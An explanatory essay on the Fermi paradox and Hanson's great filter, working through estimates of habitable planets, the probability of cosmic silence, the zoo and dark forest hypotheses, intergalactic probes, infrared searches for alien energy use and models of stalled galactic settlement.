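# The great filter and the very large number of planets

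## The Fermi paradox and the number of habitable planets

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that many civilizations exist in space and the absence of any sign of them. The expectation comes mostly from the number of places where a civilization could begin. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes multiplying that number by the probability that a civilization arises at each place. The Milky Way has so many such places that even a small probability should have produced a good number of civilizations. Yet astronomers have found no visitors, no signals and no engineering large enough to see from a distance. One proposed answer, named after the economist Robin Hanson's essay *The Great Filter*, is that something stops nearly all lifeless matter from ever becoming a civilization that spreads and becomes visible. How severe that obstacle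 would have to be depends on how many planets could have produced such a civilization.

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the extraterrestrials were over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in the summer of 1950. Jones's 1985 Los Alamos report, *Where Is Everybody?*, collects letters from the three colleagues at the table, who all remembered the question as unexpected. One of them, Herbert York, recalled that Fermi then estimated the probability of Earth-like planets, of life on such planets, and of humans given life, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. York also recalled, though he admitted his memory was hazy, that Fermi suggested interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it.

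*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) argued that a technological civilization (one at about humanity's present level or above) could learn to travel between the stars and would then fill the Galaxy within a few million years. That is short compared with the Galaxy's age of roughly ten billion years, so Hart concluded from the absence of settlers in the Solar System that there are no extraterrestrials. In 1980 Frank Tipler made a similar argument about machines that copy themselves, which could spread from star to star without their makers leaving home.

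Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that the argument is Hart's and that Fermi never suggested that extraterrestrials do not exist. The history supports at least the first point. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) replies, correctly, that the problem is just as hard under any other name, and the old name is still used.

### The Drake equation

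The estimates that York remembered look much like a formula that the American astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. The Drake equation gives the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect at present, as a product of seven factors:

number of civilizations = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of stars that have planets.
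- n_e is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets.
- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life arises.
- f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable.
- L is the average number of years for which they stay detectable.

The first six factors multiply to give the number of new civilizations per year, and multiplying that rate by L gives the number that exist at any one time. Similarly, if ten customers enter a shop each hour and each stays half an hour, about five are inside at any moment. Prantzos (2013) notes in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* that the method assumes a roughly steady rate of star formation, which is a fair approximation for the Milky Way but not for every galaxy.

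Early users of the equation estimated anywhere from fewer than a hundred civilizations to two million. Prantzos calls the exercise "rather meaningless" because for decades astronomers could measure only the first factor. They now have much better estimates of the next two. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the remaining uncertainty spans a factor of about ten in R and about a hundred in n_e. These ranges are wide by most standards, but much narrower than the uncertainty about the origin of life or of intelligence.

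Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, rearranged the equation to take advantage of this. They ask how many technological civilizations have ever arisen, whether or not they still exist. L then drops out, and the total number of stars replaces the rate at which stars form. Two quantities remain: the number of habitable planets, which astronomers can estimate, and the chance that any one of them produces a technological civilization, for which there is no theory and only one known case. Let N stand for the number of habitable planets in a stated region. (Drake used the same letter for the number of civilizations.)

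### How many stars

Frank and Sullivan's inputs give an N of about 6 × 10^10 for the Milky Way and about 4 × 10^21 for the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Because space has expanded while that light was travelling, the region now extends 46.1 billion light-years in every direction, according to Big Think's *How many stars are in the Universe?* Light from its far parts left billions of years ago, so we can't see what has happened there since.

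The larger region matters because a civilization able to cross one galaxy could perhaps also cross the gaps between galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading technology that moves at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, if one galaxy in a million had ever launched such technology, it would fill half the universe by now.

Each value of N is a number of stars multiplied by 0.2 planets per star, which implies 3 × 10^11 stars for the Milky Way. The European Space Agency's (ESA) *How many stars are there in the Universe?* gives about 10^11, with a range up to 10^12, and the University of Arizona's *How Many Stars Are in The Milky Way?* also gives about 10^11. ESA's Gaia spacecraft has observed two billion of these stars, around 2 percent, and astronomers infer the rest. Frank and Sullivan's figure is about three times the usual one, but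 this difference is small compared with the other unknowns.

For the observable universe, Frank and Sullivan use 2 × 10^22 stars. ESA multiplies stars per galaxy by the number of galaxies and gets 10^22 to 10^24, which it calls a rough number. This method is hard to apply accurately because galaxies differ so much. Small dwarf galaxies far outnumber large ones like the Milky Way, and the distant dwarfs are too faint to count. Kipping avoids this problem in an appendix by using surveys of how much mass the stars contain in a given volume of space. Dividing that mass by a typical stellar mass, half that of the Sun, gives about 10^9 stars per cubic megaparsec (a cube 3.26 million light-years on a side). The observable universe has a volume of about 1.2 × 10^13 cubic megaparsecs, which gives 1.2 × 10^22 stars, reasonably close to Frank and Sullivan's total.

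### How many planets

The 0.2 is the weaker number. It comes from a 2013 analysis of data from NASA's Kepler space telescope and counts planets in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a rocky planet with an atmosphere like Earth's could have liquid water on its surface. The zone's limits depend on the climate model. A widely used conservative version for the Sun runs from 0.99 to 1.70 times Earth's distance. The 2013 analysis used 0.5 to 2 times, which includes the orbits of Venus and Mars.

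A planet in the habitable zone is not necessarily habitable. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) lists water content, plate tectonics and magnetic fields among the other things that may matter, and adds that some habitable worlds may lie outside the zone. *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation* (2026), which re-examines 187 Kepler planets and candidates in or near the zone, also warns that being in the zone does not guarantee habitability. Every value of N given here is only a count of places where liquid water is possible.

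Kepler found planets by their transits, the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. A planet like Earth crossing a star like the Sun blocks about 80 millionths of the light for 8 to 12 hours once a year, and only about one such orbit in 200 is aligned so that we can see the transit. Kepler watched more than 150,000 stars for 1,420 days. Because the team required three transits for a detection, the longest orbit it could detect was 710 days, and much of the habitable zone around stars hotter than the Sun lies beyond that. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes what else hindered Kepler's measurement of η⊕ ("eta-Earth"), the number of rocky habitable-zone planets per Sun-like star. Most of the target stars flickered more than the Sun does. Faults in the electronics produced false transits that recurred every 372.5 days, the telescope's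 own orbital period, which is close to that of an Earth-like planet. An extended mission could have made up for this, but in 2013 a second of the four wheels that kept the telescope pointed failed.

Kepler measured the number of larger planets on shorter orbits well. The number of Earth-sized planets in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars is extrapolated from those measurements in both size and orbital distance. Fernandes and colleagues count just one detection of an Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone of a close match to the Sun, and report that adding or removing a single candidate can change an estimate by a factor of two or three. Published values range from under 1 percent to 50 percent or more, according to *Modelling the Milky Way's exoplanet population based on cosmological galaxy simulations* (2025).

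Recent work has not settled the number of habitable-zone planets per star, but it has not overturned the estimate of 0.2. The Kepler team's final analysis, from 2021, gave 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star for a conservative habitable zone. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) corrects for unresolved pairs of stars, in which the second star's light makes a transit look shallower and the planet smaller. Its model is based on planets with orbits under 100 days. When extended to longer orbits, the model gives 11 to 16 percent for a conservative zone and 17 to 25 percent for a wider one, in the scenarios where the planets circle the fainter star of the pair.

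Most stars are not like the Sun, however. The most common are small red dwarfs, whose habitable zones are so close to the star that planets there transit more often. Fernandes and colleagues cite estimates of 9, 16 and 33 percent for red dwarfs, all with wide margins of error. In *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley*, Gillis, Cloutier and Pass (2026) searched 8,134 of the smaller red dwarfs and found about 1.1 planets larger than Earth per star on orbits of up to 30 days. Small planets are common around these stars, but it is less clear whether they are suitable for life, since red dwarfs stay active for longer and may strip away their planets' atmospheres. Prantzos excludes red dwarfs, counting only stars of 0.7 to 1.1 solar masses, and estimates that one new habitable planet forms in the Galaxy every ten years, or about 10^9 over its history.

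The table places Frank and Sullivan's counts between two cruder ones. The low column combines ESA's smallest number of stars with one habitable-zone planet per hundred stars, and the high column uses ESA's largest number with one such planet per two stars.

| Region | Low N | Frank and Sullivan | High N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10^9 | 6 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Observable universe | 10^20 | 4 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^23 |

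Kipping's star density makes the high figure for the observable universe unlikely. Even so, N is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more in each region.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose each of N planets succeeds independently with probability x, where the meaning of "success" depends on the case. The expected number of successes, or the average over many repetitions, is Nx. The chance of no success is (1 − x)^N, because each planet fails with probability 1 − x and all N must fail. When x is small, this is approximately e^(−Nx), where e ≈ 2.718.

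A lottery shows how a great filter can be compatible with a very large number of planets. Suppose each ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning the jackpot, and ten million people each buy one ticket and pick their numbers at random. The expected number of winners is 1, but the chance that nobody wins is e^(−1), or 37 percent. With fifty million tickets, the expected number rises to 5 and the chance of no winner falls to 0.7 percent. With one million tickets, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of no winner is about 90 percent.

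The same calculation applies to planets. If N is 6 × 10^10 for the Milky Way and x is 10^-10, the expected number of successes is 6 and the chance of none is about one in 400. If x is 10^-12, the expected number is 0.06 and the chance of none is 94 percent. The formula assumes that planets succeed or fail independently. Their chances of success can differ, in which case x can be their average. Frank and Sullivan use this kind of arithmetic to conclude that humanity is not the only technological civilization ever to have arisen, provided that the chance per planet exceeds about 10^-24.

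Nobody has measured x, so any argument about it has to start from a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before considering the evidence. The choice of prior can greatly affect the conclusion. If x lies between 10^-12 and 1, a uniform prior spreads probability evenly along that interval, with 90 percent on values above 0.1 and only about one part in ten billion on values below 10^-10. It therefore treats very small values as almost impossible, even when it is meant to represent ignorance. A log-uniform prior spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.01 to 0.1 is as likely as 0.1 to 1. Each of the twelve orders of magnitude gets one twelfth of the probability, so the chance that x is below 10^-10 is one in six. The weakness of the log-uniform prior is that this result depends on a lower limit that somebody has to choose. Moving the limit from 10^-12 to 10^-24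 raises the chance that x is below 10^-10 from one in six to seven in twelve, without any new evidence.

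## How the great filter argument is stated

In the 1998 essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that because the sky looks lifeless, the chance that a planet produces a visible civilization must be extremely small. A visible civilization is one that has spread or built on such a scale that distant astronomers would notice it. The argument depends on what civilizations would do if they could travel between the stars, and on whether we could see the results.

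### Hanson's premises

Hanson expects at least some technological civilizations to spread through space once they can. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and humans have settled new places as technology allowed. Expansion needs only a few willing individuals. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, for example, competing peoples in Europe went instead. Hanson gives our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting an expansion at close to the speed of light within the next million years. He predicts expansion only for societies with enough internal competition for many of their members to hold different views and act on them.

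Such an expansion would be visible because colonists would rebuild the places they settled. Solar collectors made from a star's asteroids could intercept much of its light, and even a little nuclear waste dropped into a star would change its spectrum. Astronomers have found no such signs. Jupiter and the Sun are intact, and lifeless physical processes account well for how nearby stars and other galaxies look. Hanson admits that a small colony in the asteroid belt could still escape notice.

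Hanson infers that no civilization has begun a lasting expansion early enough and near enough for us to see its effects. Almost all the matter that starts on the path toward such an expansion must therefore fail somewhere along the way. The essay divides the path into nine steps:

1. The right star system, including organic molecules
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
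4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An expansion through space

Hanson says that the list is not meant to be complete. It follows the route that life took on Earth, and there may be others. Other routes would make the puzzle worse, since each would be another way for dead matter to give rise to expanding, lasting life. To explain the same silence, our own route would then have to be even harder.

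The puzzle arises because specialists have a plausible account of nearly every step. Biologists have models of how RNA began to reproduce, how cells grew around it and how cells joined into larger organisms. Economic trends and evolutionary theory suggest that a civilization like ours has a fair chance of expanding. If all these accounts were right, we would see many civilizations in the sky, so Hanson concludes that at least one of them is wrong. Some biologists had already suspected this, including Ernst Mayr, who thought humanlike tool use might be an unlikely accident because it had evolved only once.

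### The compact form

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, reduce the argument to one relation:

Npq is at most about 1

- N is the number of habitable planets in the observable universe, which they take to be around 10^22.
- p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at humanity's present level.
- q is the chance that a civilization at that level goes on to become a visible one.

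Np is the expected number of civilizations like ours, and Npq is the expected number of visible ones. Astronomers have seen none, which would be unremarkable if Npq were 1 but very surprising if it were 10. This is why the argument sets the upper limit on Npq at about 1 rather than 0. Verendel and Häggström call this limit a plausible conjecture, not a known truth.

If N is 10^22, then pq can be at most about 10^-22, but the silence fits any p and q with that product equally well. If p is 10^-22 and q is close to 1, we are probably alone. If p is close to 1 and q is 10^-22, nearly every habitable planet produces a civilization, but almost none of these civilizations becomes visible. If p and q are each 10^-11, there are about 10^11 civilizations like ours.

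### A total without a cause

The great filter is the combined improbability of the whole path, whatever produces it. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson defines it as the "sum total of all the obstacles". Despite the name, it may not involve a barrier or a catastrophe. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra point out in a 2026 paper called *The Great Filter* that the steps might take much longer than the age of the universe, so that most planets run out of time. Life could also develop along other branches that never lead to space travel.

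In the great filter argument, the improbability can be spread over several steps. Hanson's essay gives an example of eleven steps with an average pass probability of one in a hundred, which together come to 10^-22, although none of them would look extraordinary on its own. Other descriptions focus on single steps. Wilman and colleagues describe the argument as asserting at least one extremely improbable step, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes each of the nine steps as a potential great filter. Hanson's phrase "one or more of these steps" can be read the same way.

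The Drake equation uses similar factors, but Drake multiplied estimates to find an unknown number of civilizations, whereas Hanson starts from an observed number, zero, and works out what the probabilities must be. The Drake equation is also limited to the Milky Way at present and assumes that a civilization which disappears never returns, while Verendel and Häggström's relation concerns whether a civilization ever becomes visible across the observable universe. Ten thousand civilizations could be sending radio signals in the Milky Way today without contradicting the relation, provided that practically none ever expands.

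The Rare Earth hypothesis, which Ward and Brownlee proposed in their 2000 book *Rare Earth*, is one possible explanation for a great filter. They argue that microbes may be common but that complex life needs a rare combination of conditions, such as a large moon, plate tectonics and a giant planet that clears away comets. Wilman and colleagues report the objections that life elsewhere might take other paths, that Jupiter may not protect Earth as much as people once thought, and that the conditions may not be independent, since it is unclear whether Earth could have formed without Jupiter.

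Even if the hypothesis is correct, it may not fully explain why we see no other civilizations. If complex life arose on only one planet in each galaxy the size of the Milky Way, the observable universe would still have about 7 × 10^10 planets with complex life, by Frank and Sullivan's counts. Something would have to keep nearly all of them from producing a visible civilization. If the hypothesis is wrong, the absence of visible civilizations needs another explanation.

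### Civilizations that stay at home

A civilization that never leaves its star, or that hides, is not visible, so it counts as a failure in q. Hanson applies this to visiting aliens in the 2021 post *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*, arguing that if they existed, the filter would lie beyond their stage of development and its total size would not change. Doubts about whether civilizations would want to expand or be seen therefore leave pq small but change the likely reason, since the universe might be full of quiet civilizations instead of empty. Npq could be large only if astronomers were misreading the sky, perhaps because the best way to use a star's energy leaves the star looking natural.

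Several authors have argued that civilizations lose the urge to expand. Sagan and Newman wrote in 1983 that a civilization either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or gives up territoriality and aggression, and that this change must extend to every individual. Papagiannis argued that the only survivors would be those that replaced material growth with other goals. Hanson replies that these outcomes would have to be very reliable, because one exception among many civilizations, or one faction within a civilization, could fill the sky with visible activity. Neither proposal explains why there would be no exceptions, and natural selection favors them, because groups that expand will come to outnumber groups that don't.

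A government could enforce restraint within a single civilization. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a world government that stops colonists from leaving because their descendants might return to contest its power. Hanson considers this the largest part of whatever filter remains ahead of humanity. Such a government would remove the internal competition that the prediction of expansion depends on. But this would explain the silence by itself only if nearly every civilization had such a government for as long as it could travel between the stars.

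Other proposals allow some expansion, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarizes two of them. In Landis's percolation model, colonies have a limited travel range and some choose to stop expanding, so settlement spreads unevenly and leaves empty regions. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that civilizations that expand too fast collapse, while sustainable ones expand slowly or not at all. Percolation can explain why nobody has settled the Solar System, but not why we see no large-scale engineering in the regions that would be settled. Explaining that absence requires a further assumption, such as that colonists build only on a small scale.

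The force of Hanson's reply depends on how many civilizations there are. If 10^11 civilizations existed and only one in a million expanded, 100,000 would still be visible. If only five existed and each had an 80 percent chance of not expanding, the chance that none expanded would be about one in three. The reply is strong against the view that civilizations are common and restraint alone explains the silence, but much weaker if civilizations are rare for other reasons.

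The argument also depends on whether civilizations choose independently. The table shows the chance that no civilization expands if each independent decision has a 99 or 99.9 percent chance of going against expansion.

| Independent decisions | 99 percent each | 99.9 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A thousand civilizations that all follow one decision belong in the top row. A single civilization could belong in a lower row if it has many independent factions, or if each new generation can reverse the policy.

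### The zoo hypothesis

Some authors propose that civilizations do share a decision. In 1973 John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have "set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". *Life Elsewhere?* (2024), on the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, finds an earlier version of this idea in Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. In *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations...* (2024), Crawford and Schulze-Makuch conclude that technological civilizations are either extremely rare in the Galaxy or deliberately hiding from us.

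*Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), on Centauri Dreams, reports objections to the idea that alien civilizations are hiding from us. Civilizations with separate origins would all have to accept the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. Their technology would also give off waste heat, and their debris would drift into the Solar System. Amri Wandel has proposed that if the observers care only about technological societies, they need to have hidden from us for a few thousand years at most. The shorter time makes a lapse less likely, but they would still have to conceal all their other inhabited planets.

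Forgan has studied whether civilizations could share such a rule. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), he points out that the rule would have to pass from civilization to civilization without a break. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), he simulated civilizations that appear at random places and times in a ring of the Milky Way. A newcomer joins an older civilization's group if a signal from the older one could reach it before it becomes technological, while both still exist. It then develops under existing rules instead of inventing its own.

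Most settings produced several groups. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and their arrival times had a spread of one million years, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. With a spread of 100 million years, every civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300. A single group required many civilizations, average lifetimes of several million years, and gaps of at most a few million years between arrivals. Forgan considers such close timing unlikely.

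The results do not rule out the zoo hypothesis. Three groups that each had a 99 percent chance of choosing silence would all choose it 97 percent of the time, although each group would then have to police its members. With hundreds of groups, unanimous silence would be much less likely. The model also assumes that every civilization stays at its home planet, so it does not cover a first civilization that spreads through the Galaxy and enforces its rule on later ones. Defenders of the zoo hypothesis usually propose such a civilization to answer the objection that the hypothesis needs universal agreement.

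A rule for one galaxy would not explain why other galaxies look natural too. Hanson calls a rule that covers them a "common zoo", in which almost all visible matter is a nature preserve. Its keepers would have to stop every dissenter from sending signals, even though one star's energy could power an intermittent signal detectable across the universe. Hanson grants that the first civilization to expand might impose such a rule if it had a strong central government, wanted the universe to look natural and could travel faster than light. Without such travel, the great majority of civilizations would have to arrive at the same preference separately. Common ancestry might also produce a common rule. In the post *UFOs*, Hanson imagines aliens whose life came from the same source as ours and who want us to obey their ban on aggressive expansion.

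### Lane's case for concealment

Lane (2025) argues in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* that alien activity on Earth today is a hypothesis worth investigating. The argument also bears on the silence, because it gives civilizations a reason to hide even if they have not agreed to do so. Any rational civilization, whatever its goals, needs to survive and acquire resources. The need to survive leads to the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. Civilizations that evolved separately cannot easily judge each other's intentions. A harmless one may become dangerous within a few centuries as its technology improves, and a surprise attack may leave the victim unable to respond. A cautious civilization would therefore hide and destroy potential rivals. It would also avoid founding colonies, since they could reveal its location or become rivals themselves.

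This reverses Hanson's reply. One civilization that silently hunts the others is enough to keep a whole region quiet, whether or not the others understand the danger, because some hide and the hunter destroys the rest.

Lane identifies a weakness in the dark forest hypothesis. A hunter that cared only about safety would destroy inhabited planets long before technology developed there. The median potentially habitable planet in the Galaxy is about two billion years older than Earth, so such hunters would have had plenty of time to find us. Lane proposes that civilizations also want information, which a living planet keeps producing. They would send hidden, self-copying probes to watch inhabited planets, and would attack only when the danger outweighed the value of what they were learning. At 1 percent of the speed of light, the probes could travel from the center of the Galaxy to its edge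 in about five million years.

This is a plausible strategy for some civilizations, but it is much harder to use it to explain why we see no expansions anywhere. A hunter would have to remain united and stop every expansion in its region before we could see it. Lane assumes that a civilization acts as a single agent toward outsiders, which Hanson doubts. Every region where we could otherwise see an expansion would also need a hunter. Hunters in distant galaxies cannot readily coordinate, so each region again counts as a separate case. If 1 percent of a thousand regions had no hunter but did have an expanding civilization, we would expect to see ten expansions.

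If nearly all civilizations found Lane's argument compelling, there could be a hunter in every region. But Hanson predicts from the same desire for resources that civilizations will expand. Lane avoids this conclusion by arguing that an advanced civilization could make any material product at home for less than the cost of bringing it from another star, so only information is worth the journey. That may be true of goods shipped home, but colonists who use a star's matter and energy where they find it have no such shipping cost.

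## How strong a filter must be when planets are many

With so many planets, a filter that stops nearly all of them can still let a very large number through. If one habitable planet in a million produces a visible civilization, Frank and Sullivan's counts imply about 60,000 such civilizations in the Milky Way and 4 × 10^15 in the observable universe. People who object that the universe has too many planets for a great filter are right about filters of this strength.

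### How much a filter lets through

"Silence" here means that no planet in the region has produced a visible civilization. The lottery formula, e^(−Nx), gives the probability of silence, where x is now the chance that a habitable planet gets through the whole path. For silence to have an even chance, Nx must be 0.69. That makes x about 10^-11 for the 6 × 10^10 planets in the Milky Way, and about 2 × 10^-22 for the 4 × 10^21 planets in the observable universe.

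Silence goes from likely to unlikely over a fairly narrow range of Nx. Its probability is 99 percent if Nx is 0.01 and 1 percent if Nx is 4.6. The difference is a filter that lets through 460 times as many planets, which is a small factor for a quantity that could lie anywhere within twenty or more orders of magnitude.

The required strength of the filter rises in proportion to the number of planets. If N is a hundred times larger, the x that gives an even chance of silence is a hundred times smaller. For the observable universe, that x is about 7 × 10^-21 with the low count of 10^20 planets and about 10^-24 with the high count of 5 × 10^23.

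This requirement sets an upper limit on x but no lower limit, so a large number of planets rules out weak filters but not strong ones. If x were 10^-9, we would expect 60 visible civilizations in the Milky Way, and the chance of silence would be about 10^-26. But an x of 10^-30 fits the silence of the whole observable universe just as well as 10^-25 does.

Hanson makes the same point in the conclusion of *The Great Filter*, where he warns that finding some improbable steps isn't enough because "they must be improbable enough." If two steps each stop all but one planet in a million, a planet has a 10^-12 chance of passing both. This would make silence likely in the Milky Way but leave four billion visible civilizations in the observable universe.

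### Which planets count

These figures assume that we would have noticed a visible civilization on any of the N planets. Some civilizations would be too far away or too recent for us to see. If a civilization began to expand one billion years ago in a galaxy three billion light-years away, we would still see that galaxy as it was two billion years before the expansion began.

Hanson allows for this delay in a technical appendix. He divides the space around us into thin concentric shells. The light now reaching us left the more distant shells earlier. He multiplies each shell's volume by the chance, per unit of volume, that an expansion had begun there by the time this light left. The sum over all shells is the expected number of expansions whose effects should have reached us. Since we see none, the total is probably not much more than one.

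This correction depends on when civilizations arise. If they arise at a constant rate, and we ignore the expansion of space, the total is a quarter of the number of expansions that have begun in the same region. If the chance of an expansion having begun grows as the sixth power of time, most expansions are recent and the total is only 1/84 of that number. The x required for an even chance of silence then rises from 2 × 10^-22 to about 10^-20, which is still extremely small.

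Hanson notes that a lower maximum speed of travel also reduces the filter we need to explain, because slow settlers could have reached us only from nearby and slow expansions would cover less of the sky.

### Travel between galaxies

Settlers could have come from outside the Milky Way only if it is possible to travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that this is not much harder than travelling between stars. The journey takes longer, but a probe that can stay inactive for thousands of years could probably do so for millions.

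Their design starts with a self-copying machine of 30 grams, which would land on an asteroid and build whatever it needed. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probe, so it would have to carry fuel only for braking. Nuclear fission could brake a probe travelling at 50 percent of the speed of light, fusion could brake one at 80 percent, and antimatter could brake one at 99 percent. A swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would power the launches. Even in the case that needs the most energy, the swarm could power launches to every reachable galaxy in about six hours. If the machine had to weigh 500 tons instead, the same launches would take up to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

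Armstrong and Sandberg then calculate how many galaxies could have sent such probes to us by now. They get 2.57 million if the probes travel at half the speed of light and were launched two billion years ago, and 388 million if they travel at 99 percent of the speed of light and were launched five billion years ago. Such early launches are plausible because, by an estimate they cite, three quarters of the Milky Way's stars suitable for complex life are older than the Sun. If they are right, it is much harder to argue that civilizations are common and the Milky Way just happens to have no others.

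The calculation is about what physics allows, and nobody has built any of the main components. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. If there were ten times as many large dust particles between galaxies, travel beyond the small group of galaxies around our own would be difficult. They also concede that probes could take over the Milky Way discreetly with only slightly more effort, so they could have arrived without our noticing.

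### Searches for heat from other galaxies

We might be able to detect a distant civilization's engineering before any of its settlers reached us. A civilization that collects starlight must eventually give off the same energy as heat, mostly in the infrared. If it used most of its galaxy's light, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. The Ĝ survey ("G-hat", for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) looks for such galaxies.

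*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) describes a search of about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE satellite. None turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with more than 50 percent. Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so a galaxy that is forming many stars can look like an inhabited one. The survey could therefore detect only very heavy energy use.

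Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied just 129 galaxies but examined each more closely. They modeled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using its brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. To test the method, they added artificial heat to the data. They detected it in half of the elliptical galaxies when it came from 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, which have more dust, the same success rate required about 20 percent. None of the real galaxies showed such heat. From this, the team concludes with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have a civilization using a quarter of the starlight. For a civilization using 5 percent, the limit is 14.6 percent.

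Curtis and colleagues also describe B. C. Lacki's 2016 search of about three million galaxies. Lacki found none completely enclosed by a cold screen, but the search could not detect a galaxy that was only partly enclosed.

The table converts these results into filter strengths. It assumes that each surveyed galaxy has as many habitable planets as the Milky Way. For travel between galaxies, it uses the share of the universe's bright galaxies from which a civilization could have reached us.

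| What we have not found | Habitable planets | Chance per planet that makes silence an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers from within the Milky Way | 6 × 10^10 | 10^-11 |
| A civilization using 25 percent of the starlight in any of 129 galaxies | 8 × 10^12 | 10^-13 |
| A civilization using over 85 percent in any of 100,000 galaxies | 6 × 10^15 | 10^-16 |
| Settlers who left other galaxies 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light | 6 × 10^16 | 10^-17 |
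| A fully enclosed galaxy among 3 million | 2 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^-18 |
| Settlers who left other galaxies 5 billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light | 9 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^-20 |
| Any visible civilization in the observable universe | 4 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each row concerns a different kind of success. A civilization that used a tenth of its galaxy's light would not have stood out in the survey of 100,000 galaxies, so the survey provides little evidence about how often such civilizations arise. Nobody has searched most of the galaxies in the last row for waste heat, so the figure of 2 × 10^-22 depends on Hanson's broader claim that an expansion would change the look of whole regions enough for astronomers to notice without a special search.

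*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions that claim. It accepts that civilizations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread with a much weaker signature. It therefore recommends looking for artifacts within the Solar System as well as heat from distant galaxies. If most expansion is quiet, the filter against visible expansion is still strong, but much of its strength comes from how civilizations expand rather than how rarely they arise.

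### Settlement that stalls

The first row of the table assumes that settlers from anywhere in the Milky Way would have reached us and stayed. In some models, settlement stalls because the next suitable star is out of range. Most such models hold the stars still, as Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues point out in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). But real stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometers per second, so a settlement with no target in range can wait for one to arrive.

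In one model of settlement, each settled system launches ships to the nearest available system within range, and the new settlement later does the same. For a wide range of ship speeds and distances, the frontier crosses the Galaxy within 300 million years. The space behind the frontier also has time to fill. One settled system can become 100 billion in about 36 doublings, and the Galaxy is old enough for that even if each doubling takes 270 million years. So distance alone can't keep the Galaxy empty once settlement starts.

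The outcome changes if settlements die out. Each one then has to found, on average, one lasting replacement during its lifetime. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues derive a simple formula for the long-run result:

settled fraction = 1 − (time between successful launches ÷ lifetime of a settlement)

For example, if settlements last a million years and each could found a new one every 500,000 years, half of the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If settlements die before they can found new ones, the fraction falls to zero. The model also allows for few systems being suitable. This is called the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which settlers reach a world that seems habitable but cannot live there.

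In one case, where 3 percent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, a given suitable system has about a one in ten chance of having had no settlers for at least the last million years. In another run, small clusters of systems kept resettling one another while the space around them stayed empty, and the chance rose to 89 percent. Older visits would be hard to rule out. If settlers had lived on Earth for 10,000 years four billion years ago, the rocks would almost certainly show no trace of them.

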